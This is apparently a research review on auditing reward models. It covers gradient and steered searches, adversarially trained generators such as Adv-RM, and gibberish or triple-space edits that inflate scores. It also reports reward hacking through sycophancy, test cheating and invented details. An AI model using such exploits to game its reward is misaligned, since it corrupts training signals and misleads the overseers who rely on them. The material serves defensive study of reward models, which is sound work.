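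These ratings probably don't carry over to reward scores. A feature is one direction inside a network, and a garbled string that activates it strongly usually contains the pattern it detects. But a reward score depends on the whole response, so a garbled string can raise it in many ways unrelated to quality. Cardoso and colleagues draw a similar distinction between features and the behavior of a whole model, where different mechanisms can produce the same result. Fluency therefore matters more when the target is a reward score.

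But fluency does not guarantee a sensible result. In one *ContextBench* task, the search had to edit a sentence in a story about a healthcare plan so that economists would find the plan "rash". EPO's edit mentioned shingles and fever, which made the medical meaning of the word more likely. The edit worked even though it did not make the plan any more reckless.

Gradient search is not always better than scanning existing text. Thompson and colleagues looked for text that aligned a model's internal state with random directions. Without a fluency limit, EPO clearly beat a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text, but with a limit of 6 nats per token, the scan did slightly better. *ContextBench* found that EPO beat the best examples from a text collection on 95% of features, but it used a limit of 9 nats, which allows much stranger text. If an auditor wants extreme responses that read like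 normal answers, best-of-n sampling may find them as well as gradient search does.

No published study appears to have run EPO or ADAPT on a preference reward model. Christian and colleagues searched without a fluency term, and the penalty Tiwari and colleagues used does not encourage fluency. The technical obstacles are small. The language model that measures fluency must use the same tokens as the reward model, which is easy when both come from the same family. The reward scores also need rescaling, because Thompson and colleagues chose their settings for a target about as large as the cross-entropy. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation over ordinary answers to the prompt would bring it closer to that scale. The λ that matches a given β must then be divided by the same standard deviation.

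### Choosing the settings

The published settings are a reasonable place to start.

| | Thompson and colleagues (EPO) | Cardoso and colleagues (GCG) |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 12 | 10 |
| Steps | 300 | 50 |
| Shortlist per position | 512 | 512 |
| Candidates scored per step | 256 | 192, over six separate strings |
| Time on one graphics processor | About 200 seconds | About 80 seconds |

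An EPO run of this size scores about 77,000 candidates, fewer than an exhaustive search of Gemma's single tokens.

Two or three tokens are enough to reveal the effect of formatting marks, but a fluency term needs longer text to be useful. Separate searches at about 3, 12 and 30 tokens show whether the same features appear at each length. The search can also rewrite a single sentence in an otherwise fixed, ordinary answer, as *ContextBench* does with its stories. The change in score then measures the new sentence's effect. Optimizing one insertion over several answers at once and testing it on others, as Tiwari and colleagues did, helps to exclude tricks that work in only one answer.

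**Restarts.** If one run in five reaches the best region, 14 independent runs have a 96% chance of reaching it at least once. Twenty runs for each prompt and direction is a sensible minimum, with some starting from the reference policy's own answers and others from neutral or random text. Thompson and colleagues also restarted within each run by deleting all but one of the eight strings every 30 steps. The search usually recovered to a better curve within ten steps.

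A range of fluency weights is better than a single one, and should include zero and the βn of the planned training run. The limits of 6 and 9 nats come from general text, but a chat model's own answers usually have a much lower cross-entropy. Measuring cross-entropy on a few hundred samples from the reference policy gives a more relevant threshold.

The auditor should also test the search on a problem with a known answer. For example, they can choose 500 tokens, score all 250,000 two-token sequences in about four minutes, and check how often the gradient search finds the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They should also convert each final token sequence to text, tokenize it again and rescore it, because the text can split into different tokens.

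### Reporting a search that may have stopped early

If a gradient search finds a string that scores 9.68, the reward model can score at least that high, but failing to find a higher-scoring string is only weak evidence that none exists. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that one of their seven-billion-parameter reward models "resists optimization entirely", because its score fell from 0.66 with no added tokens to 0.44 with the best 100 tokens the search found. Yet when they trained a language model against the same reward model, it soon scored 1.0 by writing only a sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. The comparison is not quite fair, because the gradient search had to keep the flawed solution and the trained model could omit it. Still, the failed search did not show how easy the reward model was to exploit.

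The auditor should report "the highest score found in 20 runs", not "the highest score", and give the starting texts, the number of steps and the final score of every run. If the runs are independent and no two scores tie, one more run has a 1 in 21 chance of beating the best of 20, and another 20 runs have a 1 in 2 chance of beating it at least once. If several runs reach the same best string from unrelated starting texts, that is better evidence that the search has found the highest score it can reach than if only one run does. The search could still miss a higher-scoring string that can't be reached through a series of single swaps.

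## Steering or training a generator toward extreme scores

A researcher can also steer a language model toward high or low scores as it writes, or train it to write extreme-scoring responses without steering. Steering stays closest to ordinary text because it uses only tokens to which the language model assigns fairly high probability. Training can move much further from ordinary text, especially if the researcher doesn't require the text to be readable. A trained generator can also respond to prompts that weren't in its training data, whereas a gradient search usually has to start again for each prompt.

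### Steering one token at a time

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, steer a language model toward responses that a reward model ranks wrongly. Their method, REFORM, counts a response as a failure only if it meets two conditions:

- Its class is clear, meaning that it is unambiguously preferred or non-preferred by the standard behind the training data. Pathmanathan and Huang use safety data, where a preferred response is mainly a harmless one.
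- Its score contradicts its class. A preferred response must score below the rejected response from the original pair, or a non-preferred response must score above the chosen one.

To meet the first condition, they generate the preferred responses with a language model trained on the preference data, and the non-preferred responses with one trained on the same data with the labels reversed.

The reward model then guides the writer toward the wrong score. At each position, the search takes the five tokens that the writer π finds most likely. To lower the score of a good response, it picks the token v that minimizes

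r(x, y + v) − α · log π(v | x, y),

where y is the text so far, y + v is that text with the new token added, and α sets the weight on fluency. To raise the score of a bad response, it picks the token that maximizes r + α · log π. (The paper prints a plus sign in the first formula too, which would favor unlikely tokens, but the published code favors likely ones.)

Suppose one candidate token has a probability of 0.5 and would leave the score at 2, while another has a probability of 0.1 and would lower the score to 0. With α = 1, their totals are 2.69 and 2.30, so the search picks the less likely token. With α = 2, the totals are 3.39 and 4.61, so it picks the more likely one.

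This rule scores unfinished responses, which the reward model never learned to judge. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained only on complete responses may give partial ones any score. For example, a model could give every partial response zero and still score complete responses correctly. It would fit the training comparisons perfectly but give the search no guidance until the last token. Pathmanathan and Huang score partial responses anyway because earlier work found that this helps in practice. Doing so can make their search miss failures, but it doesn't produce false ones, because they score each finished response before counting it as a failure.

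A response can also be very unlikely as a whole even when each token is chosen from five likely ones. If the rule always picked a token with a probability of 0.1, the KL divergence from the writer would be 230 nats after 100 tokens, compared with at most 5.9 for the best of 1,000 samples. The published code picks partly at random, which reduces the divergence but sometimes picks a token with neither a high probability under the writer nor a high reward term. Many of the printed responses contain misspellings and broken phrases.

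### What the steered responses showed

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on reward models built on Mistral 7B. They compared it with two methods in which a large language model rewrites existing responses, either at random or by changing a named attribute. REFORM was clearly better at finding preferred responses with wrongly low scores, which both rewriting methods mostly failed to find. All three methods found non-preferred responses with wrongly high scores, though REFORM missed some. REFORM found more of them when it could choose from ten or more candidate tokens at each position, but the text became less readable.

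The comparison is weaker evidence against rewriting than it seems, because the attribute prompts instructed the language model to make a preferred response worse, even though the response had to remain preferred. Prompting for a low-scoring response of equal quality would be a fairer test.

The examples also show how hard it is to meet the first condition. One prompt asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The chosen response suggests glitter and confetti and scores 3.23. The rejected one suggests dirt, cat litter and crushed vitamins, and scores 0.73. REFORM produced a rambling, misspelled refusal that scores −3.56. Pathmanathan and Huang count this as a preferred response with a wrongly low score, though many raters would prefer the glitter and confetti response. They checked the class with two language models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, using a harmfulness scale that gives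 the best possible mark to any complete refusal, even one that is unnecessary and badly written.

In a second example, the user asks for help with a cyberattack. The reward model gives a refusal in erratic capitals −1.21 and a compliant answer 2.08. This is a more convincing failure, but the response marked as chosen in the dataset also complies. The reward model may therefore have learned from its data to score refusals low, or it may be reacting to the capitals. Scoring the same refusal with normal capitalization would help separate the two explanations.

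### Training a generator to split two reward models

High scores alone don't show that a reward model is wrong, since the response may really be good. Bukharin and colleagues deal with this by using a second reward model as a check. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a generator with reinforcement learning to write responses that the target model R₁ scores well and the second model R₂ scores badly. They first rescale both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The generator's reward is then

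R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x),

R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise.

The threshold T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to the reference policy's responses to the prompt. The constant C is a penalty that makes any response below the threshold worth less than any response above it. The weight λ was between 8 and 12, so a low score from R₂ counted far more than a high score from R₁.

With λ = 10, a response that scores 4 on R₁ and 1 on R₂ gets a reward of −6, while one that scores 0.5 and −3 gets 30.5. Ordinary training against R₁ would reward the first response more, but Adv-RM rewards the second far more. The method therefore finds the largest disagreements between the models, not the responses that R₁ scores highest. In one Adv-RM test, R₁ scored the generated texts about the same as ordinary responses, so an auditor who read only the top of R₁'s ranking could miss them.

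Both unusual features of the reward, the unequal weights on the two models and the threshold, were necessary. In the synthetic test, 92.9% of the texts generated for the training prompts met a strict definition of success. That fell to 16.4% with equal weights and to zero without the threshold.

### Success rates and the texts themselves

The synthetic test followed Gao and colleagues' experimental design, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. R₁ and R₂ were smaller models trained on its labels, and they differed only in the order of their training data. An attack succeeded if R₁ scored the generated response higher than an ordinary one but the gold model scored it lower. On test prompts, Adv-RM succeeded every time. Replacing words with synonyms succeeded 18.8% of the time, and plain overoptimization, in which Bukharin and colleagues trained a generator on R₁ alone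 for three times the best number of steps, succeeded 7.6% of the time.

Under the strict definition, R₁ had to score the response above average while the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM still succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 1.3% for overoptimization and 0% for synonyms. Adv-RM had an advantage because it generated four responses per prompt and submitted only the one with the largest disagreement, but that can't explain a gap this large. Overoptimization rarely succeeded, largely because its responses were often still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

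Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models, using human judges and two large language models in place of a gold reward.

| Target reward model | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Overoptimization, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
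| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Bukharin and colleagues summarize these results as success rates of over 80%, which is roughly right for the human judges but not for every judge. The human figures come from about 50 responses per method, so the last two have standard errors of 5 to 6 percentage points. They suggest that the 24% result may occur because the adversarial text also fools a language model judge. If so, a language model cannot replace human reading at this stage of an audit.

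The texts exposed a different weakness in each target. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. The Llama-Nemotron model rewarded long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the largest model rewarded answers without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks on the two Nemotron models did not transfer to each other.

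This makes the weaknesses look specific to each model, but the search method partly guarantees that result. Llama-Nemotron served as R₂ in the attacks on the other two targets, so the generator learned to avoid text that Llama-Nemotron also scored highly. The attack on Llama-Nemotron used an in-house model as R₂, so that attack's failure to transfer to the 340-billion-parameter model is better evidence that the weaknesses are model-specific.

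### What disagreement between reward models measures

In Bukharin and colleagues' synthetic setting, disagreement identified bad responses well among Adv-RM samples but would have given an auditor little help in sorting ordinary samples. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.70 on Adv-RM samples and −0.05 on ordinary samples from the reference policy. Disagreement therefore explained about 49% of the variation in gold score in the first case and about 0.25% in the second.

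The difference makes sense if small and large disagreements have different causes. Two models trained on the same comparisons in a different order will give slightly different scores to almost everything, for reasons unrelated to quality. These small differences make up most of the disagreement on ordinary text. The adversarial samples include very large disagreements. Since R₁ scored these samples about as well as ordinary responses, the disagreement comes mainly from R₂ scoring them low, as the gold model also does.

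A large disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but ranking ordinary responses by small disagreements mostly adds noise. Bukharin and colleagues kept only samples whose disagreement was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. A similar cutoff would suit an audit. The correlation on ordinary text might be stronger for two models with different pretraining, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that such models differ more in the responses they select.

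Reward models can closely agree on a score that is wrong. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose two reward models both add an undeserved point for a confident tone. Their scores would be exactly the same if a confident tone really did make responses a point better and the models were scoring it correctly.

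In the simplest version of their analysis, each model's error is the sum of a shared part c and an independent part u. For J models,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean. With two models, Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1, the average score has an error variance of 1.05 and the expected disagreement is only 0.05. With the two variances swapped, the error variance falls to 0.6 and the disagreement rises to 0.5. The pair that disagrees ten times as much is the more accurate one on average.

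Finding shared errors requires an outside measure of quality. Afrin and Shihab also show that random errors in that measure look exactly like an error shared by all reward models. A noisy gold reward will therefore make shared errors look larger than they are.

### Retraining on the failures

Both methods also produce training data. Bukharin and colleagues pair each adversarial response with an ordinary response that scores above average, and label the adversarial one as rejected. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, then attack the new model and repeat. After two rounds, their own attack no longer succeeded.

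In reinforcement learning on real data, language models trained against the hardened reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional one. In the synthetic setting, the best quality reached rose only slightly, so the main benefit was stability. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, at 84.0% compared with 83.3%. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the generator keeps producing similar texts and the reward model overfits to them.

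Pathmanathan and Huang generated variants of the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which they expected to influence the reward model most. They added the variants the model ranked wrongly to the training data, with corrected labels, and retrained. Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the first dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the second. Both drops are small, since each test set had 512 pairs and the standard error was about 2 points. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy when a language model padded, misspelled or otherwise distorted the responses, although they did slightly worse with capitalized words. The retraining had to start from scratch, because fine-tuning the existing reward model on only the new pairs reduced accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, barely above chance.

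A reward model that resists one search after retraining can still be vulnerable to others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, retrained reward models against several kinds of attack and tested each model against all of them. The attacks edited a rejected response until it outscored the chosen one. Training against gradient-guided token swaps reduced the success rate of those swaps from 95% to 68%, but swaps suggested by a language model still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%. Combining four kinds of training left the success rate of the language model's swaps at 97%, though they needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. The attacks could take up to 512 steps, and Tamber and colleagues warn that a lower limit makes a model look more robust than it is. Bukharin and colleagues' claim about two rounds is therefore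 best read as applying only to their own search.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes Adv-RM retraining in a comparison of defenses. It examines three ways a language model can exploit a reward model: agreeing with users who are wrong (sycophancy), writing at unnecessary length, and cheating to pass programming tests. The paper's own defense trains a second network to detect exploitation from the reward model's internal state, and reduces the reward when the network detects it. The reported results are for a language model with eight billion parameters.

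| | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Cheating on code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| With Adv-RM retraining | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| With Beigi and colleagues' detector | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Adv-RM retraining undid about 60% of the increase in sycophancy and 72% of the increase in length, but only 39% of the increase in cheating. Beigi and colleagues argue that Adv-RM misses fluent exploits because both of its reward models learned the same biases from the same data. Afrin and Shihab show that disagreement between reward models cannot detect this kind of error. Beigi and colleagues also retrained a reward model on exploits from their own generator, which a KL penalty kept close to ordinary text. This worked better than Adv-RM on all three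 problems, with 43.1% sycophancy, a length of 184 tokens and 32.3% cheating. Readable failures may therefore be more useful for retraining than strange ones, although Beigi and colleagues may have tuned their own method more carefully than Adv-RM.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang and colleagues went furthest from ordinary text. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise a reward model's score, in set-ups where the scored text was no longer natural language. They trained only on the scores of the target reward model, with no second reward model and no KL penalty. The main target was an eight-billion-parameter Llama-based model that ranked first on *RewardBench 2*, and they repeated the experiment on a Qwen-based model from the same developer. They tested on 100 prompts, with eight generated responses each.

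| Text | Llama-based model: average score | Share above GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model: average score | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | | 8.1 | |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| Trained gibberish, set-up A | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |
| Trained gibberish, set-up B | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |

The winning texts consist mostly of repeated code-like names, scraps of several languages and stray punctuation. When the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, one such text scored 43.75 on the Llama-based model, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. No rater would plausibly prefer the gibberish, so these scores are clearly artifacts. Code fragments also have no fixed effect on reward, since they appeared in the lowest-scoring strings in Christian and colleagues' gradient searches on a Gemma-based model, but similar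 material appears in the highest-scoring texts here.

Extreme scores show what the reward model can reward, not what it rewards in normal use. The KL penalty in ordinary training discourages the kind of text that gets these scores.

### What the random-token test proves

The gibberish must contain some structure that the reward model responds to strongly. Random tokens vary too little in score for the results to come from erratic scoring of unfamiliar text and a search that picked out a few lucky strings. On the Llama-based model, the lowest and highest of eight random strings were on average only 1.8 points apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.64, which puts GPT-5's average more than 30 standard deviations above the random strings' average, too far for any feasible number of random draws to reach.

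The generator's scores before training support the same conclusion. In set-up A, the untrained generator already wrote gibberish, but its text averaged −18.2, lower than random tokens, and only 1.1% of its responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer. Training raised the average by about 62 points, while the text remained unreadable throughout.

The test doesn't show what that structure is. The trained gibberish is highly repetitive, whereas uniformly random tokens hardly repeat, so the high score could come from repetition in general, from particular tokens, or from their order. Zhang and colleagues didn't control for repetition, but an auditor could do so by scoring short random fragments repeated to the same length. An auditor could also shuffle the tokens of a high-scoring text. If the score stayed high, the choice of tokens would matter more than their order.

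### Why the score jumped near full length

Zhang and colleagues also truncated the gibberish to see how the score changes with length, but only in set-up B on the Llama-based model. They scored the first 256 tokens, the first 512, and so on up to the full 2,048. The shortest pieces had negative scores, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. The average was still only about 7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's 17.5, but rose to 33.6 with the last 256 tokens added.

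They conclude that the effect depends on length. It may, but cutting off the end changes both the length and the ending. The reward model computes its score at the last token, so the final stretch of text could have a special influence. Training also rewarded the generator only for the complete text, so nothing encouraged it to make the first 1,792 tokens score well on their own. Scoring the last 256 tokens alone, or after a different beginning, would show whether the ending is enough to produce the effect.

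Because of the jump, a high-scoring text can look harmless until it is nearly complete. A search limited to 30 tokens would never reach the jump, and a search that discards low-scoring beginnings would abandon the text early. For the same reason, an auditor who shortens a long extreme output for readability should score the shortened version again.

### Running a trained search

Training a generator takes a lot of compute. Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial generator took about 192 GPU-hours, enough for roughly 3,500 of Thompson and colleagues' gradient searches at 200 seconds each, although the hardware and model sizes differ. Training makes most sense when an auditor wants failures on many prompts, or has access to the scores but not the weights. Steering needs no training if suitable generators already exist, and uses less compute to find readable failures.

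Training often leads a generator to rely on one method of getting high scores. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up A, the highest and lowest scores among the eight responses to a prompt differed by less than 2 points on average, and the mean score was 43.8. Hundreds of high-scoring responses may therefore be evidence of a single weakness in the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues collected responses throughout training, which can capture methods that the generator later stops using. Repeating the training with a different random seed or starting model can also uncover other methods.

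The choice of R₂ also determines what an Adv-RM search can find. The search will probably miss fewer of the target's biases if R₂ comes from another model family than if it shares the target's base model and training data. Running the search again with a different R₂ gives some idea of how much the results depend on it.

Neither Adv-RM nor Zhang and colleagues' search looked for low scores. Adv-RM could do so by rewarding the generator for responses that the target scores below average and the second model scores highly. Some of these would be good answers that the target underrates. Human judges would need to confirm which ones, since the second model can be wrong too.

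## Turning extreme examples into tested descriptions of a bias

A list of high-scoring responses usually fits several explanations. If most of them have headings, the reward model may be rewarding headings, or it may be rewarding thorough answers, which often happen to have headings. An auditor can test whether the model rewards headings by adding them to ordinary responses, changing nothing else, and scoring the responses again. If the scores don't rise, it doesn't.

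The original and edited responses form a counterfactual pair, two responses to one prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single attribute. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) built an automated search that uses such pairs. Language models propose the attributes, make the edits and judge whether the edited responses are better.

### Two measurements for each attribute

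Let y₀ be a response without attribute A, and y₁ the same response with A added. The search measures

R(A) = the average of r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) over many prompts and responses,

J(A) = the share of pairs in which a judge prefers y₁ to y₀.

The judge is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attribute counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model gives higher scores to text with the attribute, but the judge rates adding it as a change for the worse.

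The second condition is necessary because a reward model ought to reward some attributes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested preference models on pairs in which one response had been given more of a suspect feature. The models chose the version with lists and similar structure 89.5% of the time, but people mostly liked the structure too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For vagueness and for jargon, they disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs.

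A simpler measure compares the scores of responses that already have the attribute with the scores of those that don't, but it also includes the effects of anything that tends to accompany the attribute. It fails when hardly any sampled responses have the attribute.

### How the search proceeds

Wang and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 20 topics, such as Python debugging and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and generated user prompts for each. The search then runs separately on each topic:

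1. Six chat models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several answers to one prompt, sorted by score, and proposes attributes that the high-scoring ones share. It sees the scores reversed, so the answers that the reward model favors look like the bad ones. This steers it toward faults and away from obvious virtues.
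3. Another language model adds each attribute to sampled answers, which gives estimates of R(A) and J(A).
4. The program drops up to 40% of the attributes for low R(A) and up to 30% for high J(A). From the rest it keeps those with the best combinations, starting with attributes that no other attribute beats on both measures.
5. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, using the record of earlier versions, and the program tests them on new prompts. It repeats this for four rounds.
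6. The final candidates go through a validation on held-out prompts.

The search tests 320 attributes per topic, about 6,400 in all. The best of so many estimates will be too high because it is partly lucky, like the winner of best-of-n sampling, so only the held-out figures are trustworthy. For validation, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast each rewrote about 250 responses per attribute. An attribute counted as confirmed if it passed a significance test on both R(A) and J(A) with at least two of the three rewriters, after a correction for the number of attributes tested.

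### Results on one leading reward model

The target was Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model at or near the top of the *RewardBench 2* leaderboard. The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics, and validation confirmed 10 of them. The table lists some confirmed and some unconfirmed candidates, with one figure per rewriter in the order above.

| Attribute added | Topic | R(A) | J(A) | Confirmed |
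|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 | Yes |
| Triple spaces between words | Politics | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | Yes |
| A suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 | Yes |
| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | 1.73, 2.08, −0.17 | 0.32, 0.55, 0.11 | Yes |
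| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | No |
| Long bullets instead of short, punchy ones | TikTok ideas | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | No |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if two responses have equal scores and an edit adds 1.27 points to one of them, the predicted probability that it is preferred rises from 50% to 78%, which is a large effect for such a small edit.

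"Hope this helps!" failed only because the judge showed no preference for or against it. Its effect on the score is one of the most certain in the study, and a language model in training could gain nearly a point per answer by adding the phrase, which carries no information. An auditor should therefore keep a second list for attributes with a clearly positive R(A) and a J(A) near 0.5.

The long bullets show why one rewriter is not enough. GPT-5-mini's versions gained more than 6 points, while the other rewriters' versions gained about 1 point or less, so most of GPT-5-mini's gain probably came from something else it changed.

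Two of the ten confirmed attributes have weaker support than the rest: encouraging people to gather evidence and, in answers about unethical behavior, describing mistakes that get people caught. For both, R(A) passes with GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku, while J(A) passes with GPT-5-mini and Grok. Only GPT-5-mini's rewrites clearly meet both conditions. If the same two rewriters had to pass on both measures, eight confirmed biases would remain.

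### From a typo to triple spaces

The triple-space attribute started from a chance typo in a sampled response. Over four steps, the search exaggerated this small irregularity into its final form, testing whether the score kept rising. Comparing sampled responses alone probably would not have produced the attribute, because none of the responses that Wang and colleagues checked had triple spaces. On held-out political prompts, adding triple spaces raised the score by 1.0 to 1.3 points, but the judge preferred the version with them only 2% of the time.

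Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The effect was clearly positive on 11, including conspiracy theories (+2.37) and questions about the model's consciousness (+2.31). It was close to zero on two, and clearly negative on seven, including Python debugging (−2.20), explanations of science (−2.34) and workplace emails (−3.68). The average over the 20 topics is +0.07. "The model rewards triple spaces" is therefore true of political questions but false in general, so a tested description has to name the kind of prompt it applies to.

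The change of sign might also occur because odd spacing obscures whatever the score normally depends on and pulls the score toward a middle value. This would raise the scores of poor answers and lower those of good ones without the model rewarding the spacing itself. If so, triple spaces should raise scores most where the original answer scored lowest, both within each topic and between topics.

### Finding the right level of description

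The search can also describe a bias too narrowly. On questions about plausible but made-up events, it proposed quotations from named officials and claims to have just run a search. In one example, a chat model declined to say whether a newspaper had printed a correction, and the rewriter added a denial from an invented editor-in-chief.

Wang and colleagues suspected a more general bias behind such cases. Before looking at the test results, they wrote a broader attribute, which adds invented details about the event that are false but not obviously so. They told the rewriters to keep refusals as refusals, so that the measured effect would not come from answering the question. R(A) was +2.52, twice the effect of the quotations, and the judge preferred the edited version in only 15.6% of pairs. A gap of 2.52 corresponds to a prediction that humans would prefer the edited version about 93% of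 the time.

This result is more worrying than the triple-space result because the text is fluent and chat models already invent details. Wang and colleagues speculate that such rewards help explain why RLHF makes language models more convincing. They also advise reading the attributes and pairs by hand at the end, since a confirmed attribute may be a special case of a broader one.

### Does repeated variation help, and what does the search miss?

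To find out whether the rounds of variation were worthwhile, Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each tested 320 attributes per topic. One used five rounds of testing with four variations per survivor, another used three rounds with eight, and the third tested all 320 at once. They summarized each result with a score that discounts repetition:

diversity-adjusted strength = the sum of R(A) · (1 − similarity to the closest stronger attribute).

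Two attributes with R(A) of 2.0 and 1.5 together count as 3.2 if their similarity is 0.2, but only 2.3 if it is 0.8. The five-round search did best overall, followed by the three-round search and then the one-shot search. The evidence is thin, because each search was run only once and the results cover only six topics. Wang and colleagues say firm conclusions would need more runs.

They also planted biases to test whether the proposal step could detect them. They added a bonus to the scores of responses that opened with a word like "Certainly", had section headers or used lists, then added random noise to the scores. The step often proposed the right attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It did worse when nearly all or nearly none of the responses had the attribute. Each condition had only ten trials.

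Success with almost no signal is not entirely reassuring, because all three biases are well-known habits of chat models and a language model could propose them without using the scores. The test supports Wang and colleagues' claim that the search is unlikely to miss obvious, common biases, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

In a hand-written test by Fein and colleagues, all five reward models, including this one, scored wrong answers to factual and reasoning questions higher when the answers were direct than when they began with an admission of uncertainty. This bias is absent from the ten, and none of the 20 topics was designed to test for it. It is worth testing known problems directly as well as searching for new ones.

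### Describing how a reward model scores ordinary pairs

Other methods start from pairs of ordinary responses and try to explain which one scores higher. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe ARGO, a method from OpenAI that summarizes a reward model as a rubric, a written list of grading criteria. A language model judge applies the rubric to pairs of responses, and the best rubric minimizes

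the average of KL(reward model's preference ‖ judge's preference given the rubric).

Each preference is a probability that one response is better than the other. If the reward model assigns a probability of 0.88, a judge that assigns 0.6 incurs a loss of 0.19, and a judge that assigns 0.12 incurs a loss of 1.51. The rubric therefore has to reproduce both the direction and the strength of the preferences.

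ARGO trains another language model to write these rubrics. In each round, it generates candidate rubrics, scores them by the judge's agreement with the reward model, trains the writer to favor the higher-scoring ones, and revises the writer's instructions based on earlier attempts.

Sodhi and colleagues applied the method to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ChatGPT's users and the other on those of experts familiar with OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first model ranked concrete deliverables above accuracy, describing them as valued "even if minor inaccuracies". It also listed a preference for accepting the user's premise. The expert rubric penalized made-up specifics and false claims to have used a tool. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so the contrast doesn't reflect taste alone. For a third reward model, trained on comparisons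 of web pages, the rubric ranked appearance above function, and the model preferred a good-looking page with broken buttons.

Rubrics trained on the reward model's preferences reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs from the first group, so even a good rubric leaves a lot unexplained. The judge would also agree with the reward model fairly often without any rubric, and we need that baseline to tell how much the rubric adds. Overall accuracy doesn't test individual criteria, because a rubric could predict well and still contain a criterion that has no effect on the score.

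He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, test individual explanations. They show a language model, the explainer, a pair of responses and which one scored higher, and train it to state short reasons for the difference, such as "restates the question before answering". A rewriter then adds the stated behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. They train the explainer to prefer explanations that pass, then test it on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models.

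| Source of explanations | Judge can pick the higher-scoring response from the explanation | Both edits change the score as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of attributes | 72–74% | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o | 75–79% | 35–38% |
| RewardExplainer | 82–92% | 38–48% |

The gap between the two columns shows the risk of explaining extreme examples by reading them. An explanation can correctly describe how two responses differ and still be wrong about why their scores differ. Even the trained explainer's statements fail the editing test more often than they pass it.

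The test is also fairly lenient. Any change in the right direction counts, however small, and two changes in random directions would both be right 25% of the time. The choice of responses also makes success more likely. Chance probably lowered the score of the lower-scoring response in each pair somewhat, so almost any rewording will tend to raise it, and almost any rewording of the higher-scoring response will tend to lower its score. Making unrelated edits of similar size would show how much of the success rate comes from this effect.

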